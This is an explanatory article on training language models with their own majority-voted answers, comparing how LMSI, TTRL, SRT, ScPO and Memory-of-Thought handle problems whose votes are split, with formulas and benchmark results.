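# Self-training on majority-voted answers and the loss of split-vote problems

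## How does a model train on its own majority answers?

Majority-vote self-training is a way to improve a language model on problems that come without answers. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, a program counts the final answers, and training pushes the model towards the most common one, as if it were correct. Researchers have applied it mostly to mathematics, where a solution ends in a number that a program can compare with others.

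Ordinary training on mathematics needs a gold label for every problem, meaning a reference answer from a person or a trusted source. Gold labels are expensive to collect, and they don't exist for problems that no one has solved. Majority answers are attractive because they take only computing time to produce. On some problems, however, the model's solutions scatter over so many answers that even the most common one has little support. The model may well have a lot to learn from these split-vote problems, but the vote is also least reliable on them.

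### Sampling, extracting and counting

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same solution on every run. Sampling draws the token at random from these probabilities, so a second run can give a different solution. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1, it picks unlikely tokens more often than those probabilities imply. A rollout is one complete solution sampled in this way.

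*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a set of rollouts. The problem is to find how much Stefan's family spends if they order a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, and tip 20% of the total. One rollout adds $10 and $80, multiplies the $90 by 1.2 and gets $108. Another calculates the $18 tip separately, adds it to the $90 and also gets $108. A third leaves out the appetizer, adds a $16 tip to $80 and gets $96. The majority answer is $108, and its vote share, the fraction of rollouts that reach it, is two thirds.

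Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this vote under the name self-consistency. They prompted a model with a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), sampled a set of rollouts, and took the most frequent final answer:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

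Here $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$, $m$ is the number of rollouts, and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The "majority" may be only a plurality, since an answer with 20% of the votes wins if every other answer has less.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do, which would make the most frequent answer more reliable than a single one. When calculating a restaurant bill, for example, a model can leave out the appetizer, get the tip wrong, or multiply incorrectly, and each mistake usually leads to a different number.

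A program must extract the answers before it can count the votes. Wang and colleagues' examples all end with the phrase "The answer is", so for arithmetic their parser took the first number after that phrase. *RoiRL* (2025) describes a later self-training method whose parser takes the contents of the first `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command for framing a result. The program must also recognize when two answers are the same. The strings "0.5" and "1/2" differ, so a naive comparison would split the votes for one answer. The *RoiRL* procedure therefore converts answers into algebraic objects and compares those, or compares the text if the conversion fails. It breaks ties at random. Some apparent disagreement among rollouts can thus come from notation, so the accuracy of the vote share depends on the parser.

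With 40 rollouts per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Small models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM had assigned to the rollout, but the best weighted version reached 74.1%, no better than a plain count. PaLM had assigned nearly the same probability to all the rollouts, right or wrong.

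The method only works when answers can match. Two correct essays or two correct proofs will share almost no sentences, so finding a majority among them requires some other measure of agreement.

Papers on this topic often report two kinds of measures, pass@k and maj@k. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. This makes pass@1 the average accuracy, which researchers estimate by sampling several rollouts and taking the fraction that are correct. The second, maj@k, is the accuracy of the majority answer among k rollouts. For Stefan's bill, the three rollouts give a pass@1 of two thirds, and the majority answer is correct.

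A model's pass@16 can be much higher than its maj@16. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With 16 independent rollouts, pass@16 is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, about 97%, but maj@16 is close to zero because the wrong answer is nearly always the most common. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) report a considerable gap of this kind in their own models in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, which describes a winning entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems. On a problem like the one above, a training method that treats the majority answer as correct will treat every correct rollout as a mistake.

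### Fine-tuning on the rollouts that win the vote

Training on majority answers builds on classical self-training, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes. A teacher model learns from labelled examples and predicts labels for unlabelled ones, and a student model then learns from both. The predicted labels are called pseudo-labels, and a common safeguard is to discard those in which the teacher has low confidence.

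Huang and colleagues applied this to reasoning, with the majority answer as the pseudo-label and the model as its own teacher. They called the result Language Model Self-Improved (LMSI). They started from PaLM-540B and a set of training questions, and did not use the gold labels. For each question, the model wrote 32 rollouts at temperature 0.7, and only those that reached the most common answer went into the training set. For Stefan's bill, both $108 rollouts would stay, so the model would train on two different routes to the same total. The procedure doesn't check whether the winning answer is right, and it keeps the winning rollouts even when their vote share is low.

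Each surviving rollout then appeared in four formats, to keep the model from fitting itself to one style of prompt:

- worked examples with reasoning, then the question, with the full reasoning as the target;
- examples that show only answers, then the question, with the bare answer as the target;
- the question alone plus "Let's think step by step", with the full reasoning as the target;
- the question alone, with the bare answer as the target.

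That makes up to 128 training items per question. Fine-tuning on them ran for 10,000 steps in batches of 32. Each step adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable, given the text before it. The discarded rollouts have no direct effect, so training can make $96 less likely only by making other solutions more likely.

On GSM8K, accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Accuracy from a single greedy solution rose more, from 56.5% to 73.5%, so one solution after training was almost as accurate as a vote before training. Accuracy with voting also rose from 78.2% to 83.0% on DROP, a reading-comprehension test that needs arithmetic, and from 90.0% to 94.4% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. These results are from 2022 and are out of date as measurements of what models can do, but they still matter because the training data contained no gold labels. People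 did write the few worked examples in the prompts.

Most of the gain came from training on the written reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the two bare-answer formats, greedy accuracy with reasoning on GSM8K reached 61.6%, compared with 73.5% when the training included written reasoning. They also had the model invent its own questions from ten real ones, and training on those brought accuracy with voting to 78.1%. A model trained on questions from six datasets also improved on six others, for instance from 35.8% to 39.0% on the algebra problems of AQuA.

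A similar method lowered accuracy in a much smaller model. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers sampled seven rollouts per item at temperature 1 from a compact model that reads images and text. They kept answers with a confidence above 0.5, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle. They guess that a small model writes nearly identical chains of reasoning, so a consensus mostly reflects the model's own bias. This is only a guess, and the task differed from PaLM's as much as the model did, but the drop in accuracy is a reason not to assume that the PaLM result holds generally.

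### Rewarding agreement with the vote

LMSI takes its vote once, before training. In 2025, two groups working at the same time put the vote inside a reinforcement-learning loop, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the attempts that earned more. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method test-time reinforcement learning because it trains on the test problems themselves, with the answers hidden. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) calls its method Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT, and applies it mainly to large unlabelled training sets.

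Both use the same reward. For a rollout $y$ with final answer $a(y)$, and majority answer $\tilde{y}$,

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = \tilde{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In each training step, the current model writes rollouts for a batch of problems. The program then takes a vote on each problem, assigns the rewards, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The next step repeats this with the updated model. A problem that returns later gets a new vote, so its pseudo-label can change during training. The standard procedure for training reasoning models on mathematics is the same, except that it uses a gold label instead of the majority answer. A team that already has a training program needs to rewrite only the reward function, which Zuo and colleagues do in about a dozen lines of code.

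How does a reward of 1 or 0 change a model with billions of parameters? Through a policy-gradient update, "policy" being the usual word in reinforcement learning for the thing that chooses the actions, here the language model. In its simplest form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, which training tries to increase, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes rollout $y$ given problem $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The bracket in front is the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus $\bar{r}$, the average reward of the rollouts for the same problem. Its size sets how far to move the parameters, and its sign sets whether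 to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

On Stefan's bill the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which average 2/3. The two $108 rollouts each have an advantage of +1/3 and become more likely, while the $96 rollout has an advantage of −2/3 and becomes less likely. In general, if the majority answer has a vote share of $s$, each rollout that gave it has an advantage of $1 - s$ and every other rollout has an advantage of $-s$. If all the rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

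This differs from LMSI in two ways. First, rollouts that lose the vote push the model away from their answers, whereas LMSI left them out. Second, the vote changes as the model trains. Each update still treats the majority answer as fixed, although that answer came from the parameters being updated.

### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues had the model write 64 rollouts per problem for the vote and then trained on only 32 of them, which saves computing. They updated the model with GRPO, a variant of the policy gradient that compares rollouts within a group. They trained separately on each benchmark and made more passes over the smaller ones, with 80 episodes on AIME 2024, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. These three benchmarks are collections of mathematics problems, and AIME is the hardest. The fourth benchmark, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions. They measured pass@1 by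 averaging over 16 rollouts per question. The scores below are percentages before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
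| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024. That test has 30 problems, so the model went from solving about four on an average attempt to about twelve. On GPQA, a test of science questions, the same model fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7. GPQA shows the smallest gain for every model in the table, so the method looks much stronger on mathematics than on science. Mathematics results were still mixed for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, another model that Zuo and colleagues tried, which fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME but gained about ten points on MATH-500.

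The models trained on the test questions, though not on the answers, so their scores are not comparable with those of a model that has not trained on those questions. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this difference in set-up. They also tested for transfer and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on one benchmark, improved on the others too, which memorising test items alone would not easily explain.

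Some of the starting scores are oddly low. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of problems at the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 36.3% at the middle level, although models usually do better on easier problems. Its solutions to the easiest problems also averaged 2,339 tokens, under a limit of 3,072, and training cut that to 624. Part of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from the model learning to finish its solutions and state its answers cleanly, which is useful but isn't new mathematical ability. The gain also depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after training, although its sampled score doubled. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the greedy score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, so its improvement doesn't depend on the decoding method.

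Zuo and colleagues make a stronger claim, that TTRL can raise a model's accuracy above its initial maj@n, which they describe as the limit of traditional self-training such as LMSI. A model that learns only from its own majority answers would be expected to end up about as accurate as those answers were at the start. On AMC, however, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. LMSI had also exceeded this limit in some cases. In Huang and colleagues' results, a single greedy solution after one round of LMSI fine-tuning beat the original vote on three of six benchmarks, for example by 93.0% to 90.0% on OpenBookQA. A model can improve on its original vote because what it learns on one problem carries over to others.

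It is less clear whether the fresh votes explain the gain. Zuo and colleagues partly credit them, reasoning that a better model produces better votes, which in turn improve training. Shafayat and colleagues tested a version of SRT that took all its votes from the model before self-training. It performed about as well as standard SRT and trained more stably.

Their main experiments are the cleaner test in one respect, because they measured accuracy on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 rollouts per problem. All 32 rollouts were used for training, but only those with a readable answer counted in the vote, and problems with no readable answers were dropped. Separate runs used 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled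 the base model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When trained on MATH or the older AIME problems, the model matched the peak of one trained with gold labels. When trained on DAPO, it reached about 75% of the gold-label result before its accuracy began to decline.

*TTPO* (2026) describes a method that also takes its labels from the majority vote but treats rollouts that match the vote differently from those that don't. In tests on Qwen3 models, it outperformed TTRL at every size. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 61.1, slightly above the 60.7 of an untrained model twice its size.

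### Use in released models

Developers of released models have documented using voting, though mostly for tasks related to labelling rather than for labelling itself. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for questions from websites and forums, used in making phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, the team generated several answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent. The vote in that passage selects questions rather than supplying their labels. On the paper's discussion page at Hugging Face, one of the authors added that the filter helps mainly with harder mathematics and science questions, and that a second language model can put the final answers into a common format so they can be counted.

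NVIDIA's OpenMath-Nemotron models come closer. Moshkov and colleagues assembled 540,000 problems to train them. Almost two thirds of these, 350,000, had no extracted answer to check solutions against, either because they had converted the problem from a proof or because the forum discussion yielded no answer. For these problems, they treated the most common answer among the candidate solutions as correct and removed the solutions that disagreed with it. This is LMSI's filter at a large scale. But two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generated the solutions that the OpenMath-Nemotron models trained on, so this is distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

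The published examples of training a model on its own majority answers are research experiments. PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), the method's public code repository, reports that NeurIPS accepted the paper but names no deployed model that uses the method. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a deployed model with LMSI, TTRL or SRT. Companies disclose little about how they train their leading systems, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence either way.

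## What does each method do with a problem whose votes are split?

Majority-vote training methods treat split votes very differently. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO, 2024) and Memory-of-Thought (2023) discard a problem if its rollouts disagree too much. LMSI keeps the problem but takes fewer training examples from it. Huang and colleagues describe the solutions that LMSI trains on as "high-confidence", although their main recipe would accept an answer with 9 votes out of 32. TTRL and SRT train on the problem in full, and they reinforce each rollout behind a narrow winner more strongly than one behind a near-unanimous winner.

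### Discarding problems with a weak majority

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the vote for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. The model wrote eight rollouts for each mathematics problem. A program picked a winner at random from the rollouts with the most common answer, and a loser from those with the least common answer. The pair went into the training set only if the most common answer had at least half of the votes. A 5–2–1 vote therefore produces a pair, while a 3–3–2 vote produces nothing.

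ScPO also gives each surviving pair a weight, which depends on the margin of victory:

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

Here $y^+$ is the winner, $y^-$ is the loser, $V$ counts the votes for a rollout's answer, and $k$ is the number of rollouts. A 7–1 vote has a weight of 0.75 and a 5–2–1 vote has a weight of 0.5. A 4–4 tie passes the filter, but its weight is zero, so it has no effect on the model.

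The weight multiplies the whole training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+)}{M_t(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^-)}{M_t(y^-)}\right)+\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+)\right]$$

$M_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the current model writes rollout $y$, and $M_t(y)$ is the same probability at the start of the training round. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $|y^+|$ is the winner's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The $\sigma$ term improves when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was at the start of the round. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, as in LMSI.

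A unanimous vote poses a different difficulty because it has no losing answer. To look for one, Prasad and colleagues had the model write eight more rollouts at a higher temperature (1.2 instead of 0.7). They needed this step because training makes the rollouts agree more often.

They trained Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for two rounds and collected new votes before the second, so a problem that failed the filter in the first round could still return. For the second round they raised the bound to 70% of the votes on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, a harder dataset. Even so, the number of original MATH problems in training doubled from about 600 to 1,200.

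The filter removes a much larger share of difficult problems. In the first round, about 5,300 of the 6,700 original GSM8K problems went into training, compared with 600 of 6,700 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues write that around a quarter of the MATH problems had a clear majority, which is hard to reconcile with the 600, but by either figure the filter removed most of the dataset. They made up for some of the loss by having a model write new problems, which went through the same filter.

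After two rounds of ScPO, greedy accuracy rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. A similar method that chose its pairs with gold labels reached 64.3% and 20.3%. ScPO came close even though it discarded problems with split votes, but the comparison isn't quite even because ScPO also trained on thousands of model-written problems that the gold-label method did not have.

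### How strict should the filter be?

Prasad and colleagues tested four bounds on MATH, training for one round with each. The percentages determine how many of the eight votes are needed. The accuracy gap is the winners' accuracy minus the losers' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Minimum vote share | Votes needed out of 8 | Training pairs | Accuracy gap | Test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
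| 10% | 1 | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 3 | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 4 | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 6 | under 700 | 68 | 14.8% |

A bound of 10% removes nothing, since every majority answer has at least one vote out of eight. Training at that bound still beat the untrained model's 14.5%. Requiring half the votes gave the best result. The strictest bound gave the cleanest pairs but almost no improvement. Prasad and colleagues suspect that it left too few pairs, under 700, to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

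That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because quality and quantity change together. Training on equal numbers of pairs at each bound would separate the two. The differences are also small, with the half-vote bound beating no filter by 1.9 points, or about 96 of the 5,000 test problems. Prasad and colleagues chose the bound by measuring accuracy on held-out problems with gold labels, so a team with no labels would have to guess the bound.

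Weighting by margin also helped. Giving every pair a weight of 1 lowered greedy accuracy after the first round from 61.0% to 58.5% on GSM8K and from 17.4% to 15.9% on MATH. The advantage was smaller after the second round, and with voting at test time the unweighted version scored higher on MATH, at 25.6% to 24.6%.

A suitable bound also depends on the kind of answer. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a complete grid, Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts and required only two matching grids in the first round. Two rollouts rarely produce the same grid, so two votes out of 16 are probably better evidence there than for a problem whose answer is a small whole number.

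### Filtering by the spread of answers

*MoT* (Li and Qiu, 2023) describes Memory-of-Thought, which applies a stricter filter without changing the model's parameters. In the main experiments, ChatGPT answers a large set of unlabelled questions, and a program saves some of the solutions. ChatGPT is later given four of the saved solutions as worked examples with each test question. Choosing which solutions to save is much the same problem as choosing which to train on, because a saved solution with a wrong answer can mislead the model.

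For each question, ChatGPT writes 16 rollouts. The filter looks at the answer entropy, a measure of how widely the rollouts spread over different answers:

$$u = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the fraction of rollouts that gave answer $a$. The entropy is zero if all the rollouts agree and grows as the votes scatter. Li and Qiu discard a question if its entropy is above 0.3, and otherwise save one random rollout that gave the majority answer. They don't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a 15–1 vote has an entropy of 0.23 and passes, while a 14–2 vote has 0.38 and fails. With base 2, even a 15–1 vote would fail.

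The share of questions the filter keeps depends heavily on the dataset. It kept 19,334 of 97,467 algebra questions from AQuA but 9,003 of 10,000 questions from ComV, where the task is to identify which of two sentences makes no sense.

Without the filter, accuracy dropped, and on some datasets it fell slightly below that of ordinary prompting with a few worked examples. With the filter, Memory-of-Thought averaged 69.2 across ten datasets, compared with 65.5 for ordinary prompting. A version that used gold labels to remove wrong solutions averaged 71.3, so the wrong solutions that got past the filter still lowered accuracy. In a trial on OpenBookQA, bounds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gave similar results.

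Entropy and ScPO's margin can rank split votes differently. Suppose 16 rollouts split 8–8 on one problem, while on another, eight agree and the other eight each give a different answer. The vote share is one half in both cases. The tie has lower entropy (0.69, compared with 1.73), so an entropy filter ranks it as more certain. ScPO gives the tie a weight of zero and the scattered vote a weight of 7/16. If mistakes tend to scatter, which is the assumption behind voting, ScPO ranks these two problems better. Li and Qiu did find entropy slightly better than vote share on the DROP dataset, where it left more accurate solutions after discarding the same fraction of questions.

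### Taking fewer examples from a split vote

LMSI applies a confidence filter only to questions that the model wrote itself. Huang and colleagues kept those with a "highly confident answer" but gave no numerical threshold. Filtering is also useful here because some invented questions may have no answer, a reason Prasad and colleagues mention for filtering their own model-written problems.

For questions from existing datasets, LMSI sets no minimum vote. It writes each winning rollout in four formats, so a problem whose winning answer gets 30 of 32 votes produces 120 training examples, and one whose winning answer gets 9 produces 36. Fine-tuning treats all examples alike, so if the program draws them at random, the model trains on the 30-vote problem a little over three times as often as the 9-vote problem.

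Huang and colleagues argue that wrong majority answers usually have fewer votes and so add little noise. This protects the model less on a hard dataset, where many problems may have weak majorities. Four problems with 9 votes each produce 144 examples in total, more than the single problem with 30 votes.

LMSI also gives more weight to problems that the model already solves consistently. A unanimous vote produces the full 128 examples, although the model probably has little left to learn from that problem.

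Later papers have described or used LMSI with a hard filter, which the original method lacks. Li and Qiu describe LMSI as filtering by the number of agreeing rollouts. Prasad and colleagues added a consistency filter to their LMSI baseline, and for Llama-3, LMSI's first-round training sets were the same size as ScPO's. Their LMSI result on GSM8K, 56.7% after two rounds, is therefore for a version that discards problems with split votes. Comparing it with ScPO mainly shows the benefit of ScPO's weighted preference pairs over plain fine-tuning, and doesn't show whether the filter helped.

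### Training on every vote

Zuo and colleagues note that TTRL doesn't filter its data, and SRT drops only problems with no readable answer. (Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on just the easiest third of a dataset, but that isn't part of the basic method.) Many of the votes that TTRL and SRT train on can therefore be very weak. On AIME 2024, the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the base model's answers before TTRL. ScPO's half-vote rule would discard a problem with that vote share, but TTRL trains on it.

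The advantage, which sets the size of each rollout's push, is the reward minus the average reward in the simple policy gradient. TTRL uses GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *VAA-CSEC* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in Chinese text, gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If the majority answer has a vote share of $s$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Dividing the simple advantages, $1-s$ and $-s$, by it gives

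$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}.$$

If all 16 rollouts for a problem agree, every advantage is still zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the vote is 12–4, then $s$ is 0.75, and each of the 12 majority rollouts gets an advantage of +0.58 while each of the other four gets −1.73. If the vote is 6–5–5, then $s$ is 0.375, and each of the six majority rollouts gets +1.29 while each of the other ten gets −0.77.

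Unanimous problems therefore drop out of the reward-based update, the reverse of what happens in LMSI. A narrow winner gets more than twice as much push per rollout as a 12–4 winner. At the 16.6% vote share from AIME, the push is +2.24 per majority rollout, nearly four times that of the 12–4 vote.

Fewer rollouts get that larger push, however, so the total push varies less from problem to problem. The table below gives the sum of the positive advantages for each vote, with and without the division. The negative advantages always add up to the same size.

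| Vote | Majority / other, with division | Total upward push | Majority / other, without division | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–0 | 0 / none | 0 | 0 / none | 0 |
| 15–1 | +0.26 / −3.87 | 3.87 | +0.06 / −0.94 | 0.94 |
| 12–4 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 6.93 | +0.25 / −0.75 | 3.00 |
| 6–5–5 | +1.29 / −0.77 | 7.75 | +0.63 / −0.38 | 3.75 |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes all the numbers smaller, but a higher learning rate could make up for that, so the ratios matter more. The 6–5–5 vote has twice the total push of the 15–1 vote with the division and four times without it, so leaving it out shifts learning further towards split votes. In both versions, the total is largest when the majority answer has half of the votes. These totals are only a rough guide to how much the model changes, since that also depends on the direction in which each rollout moves the parameters.

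SRT's experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others, which for 16 rollouts multiplies the undivided figures by 16/15. SRT also applies a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, even when a vote is unanimous.

Neither TTRL nor SRT accounts for the margin of victory. A 6–5–5 vote produces the same advantages as a vote in which six rollouts agree and the other ten all differ, because only the winner's share enters the formula. A single rollout can also reverse the update. If one of the six had given the second answer, making the vote 5–6–5, the five still giving the first answer would get −0.77 each instead of +1.29, and the six giving the second would get +1.29. ScPO would give this one-vote lead a weight of only 1/16, even if its filter let the problem through.

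### The methods side by side

The table below applies each method's rules to the same three votes among 16 rollouts, although the original experiments used different numbers of rollouts. It assumes ScPO's half-vote bound and natural logarithms for Memory-of-Thought. The SRT figures leave out the factor of 16/15.

| Method | 16–0 | 12–4 | 6–5–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO | One pair, if extra rollouts produce a loser | One pair with weight 0.5 | Nothing |
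| Memory-of-Thought (saves examples, no training) | One saved solution | Nothing | Nothing |
| LMSI, questions from datasets | 64 examples | 48 examples | 24 examples |
| LMSI, questions the model wrote | 64 examples | Depends on an unpublished bound | Probably nothing |
| TTRL | No update | 12 rollouts at +0.58, 4 at −1.73 | 6 rollouts at +1.29, 10 at −0.77 |
| SRT | No update from the reward | 12 rollouts at +0.25, 4 at −0.75 | 6 rollouts at +0.63, 10 at −0.38 |

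## How often is the majority answer right, and what does the vote share reveal?

LMSI gets more training examples from questions with a higher vote share, and ScPO filters out questions with a low one. How well either method limits the damage from wrong answers depends on how closely vote share tracks correctness.

### Accuracy at different vote shares

Huang and colleagues used the gold labels for the GSM8K training questions to plot how often PaLM-540B's majority answer was right at each vote share, out of 32 rollouts. Accuracy rose with vote share, closely enough that they call the vote share well calibrated. (If calibration were perfect, answers with 80% of the votes would be right 80% of the time.) They use this plot as evidence that wrong majority answers add little noise to LMSI's training.

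The relation between vote share and accuracy can be much weaker on questions harder than GSM8K's. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 rollouts per question from each model. The table shows how often the majority answer was right, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
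|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% (56) | 30.4% (79) |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% (83) | 33.3% (84) |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% (59) | 28.6% (35) |

Qwen's strongest majorities were right only about half the time, and Llama's were right no more often than its weakest ones. For Qwen, a hard filter that required half the votes would have kept 142 questions and discarded more than a quarter of the total, while raising the share of correct labels from 37% to 38%.

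Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's. A single Llama solution was right 27.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the vote share could be expected to track correctness only weakly. Llama's top group also had only 35 questions, so the small drop there could be due to chance. Both models are small and had no special training in long reasoning, and Bahuguna could not run the same test on reasoning models within budget.

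More capable models can also agree on wrong answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports a test on financial questions in which a standard agreement filter passed 90% of the data, including 60% of the errors. According to Bahuguna's summary, the test measured agreement across rewordings of a question instead of repeated rollouts, and the models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered about nine questions in ten correctly. At that accuracy, roughly 40% of the rejected answers would be wrong, compared with about 7% of those that passed. In 77.7% of the errors that passed, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version of the question. Neither a stricter threshold nor combining models removed these errors.

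In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one rollout was right in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the rollouts 43% of the time (confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, no rollout was right, so no method of counting votes could have recovered the correct answer.

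Wu, Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex tasks are often a "logical minority". Ma and Zhang's figures support this for a substantial share of the cases where the majority answer was wrong, but for these models the majority answer was usually right.

Confidence doesn't identify correct rollouts in the minority either. Bahuguna compared the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the option letter it wrote with the probability of the next most likely letter. The ratio was typically at least 780 million to one, even in rollouts that disagreed with the majority. Bahuguna found no detectable difference in this ratio between correct and incorrect rollouts for the same question.

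### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that introduced self-consistency) separate two causes of a wrong label in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. With unlimited rollouts, the vote would settle on the model's most probable answer, and they call it population-majority bias when that answer is wrong. With a limited number of rollouts, a different answer may win by chance, which they call finite-rollout variation.

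Their formulas assume that each problem has only two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, $m$. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout is correct. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ rollouts misses the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

$$U_m = (1-B)\,V_m + B\,(1-V_m).$$

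If the most probable answer is right, the label is wrong only when the majority vote in the sample goes to a different answer, so $U_m = V_m$. If the most probable answer is wrong, the label is correct only when sampling noise gives a different answer the majority, so $U_m = 1 - V_m$.

More rollouts reduce the noise quickly. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to show that

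$$V_m \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, but it also depends on how far $\rho$ is from one half. Near one half, the bound is almost useless because the model barely favors one answer over another. If $\rho$ is 0.51, a majority vote over 33 rollouts still misses the better answer 45% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of problems on which the most probable answer is wrong, and suppose $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every problem. The average rate of wrong labels then differs from $\alpha$ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. Sampling more answers per problem brings the error rate closer to $\alpha$ but doesn't change $\alpha$ itself, which is constant for a fixed model.

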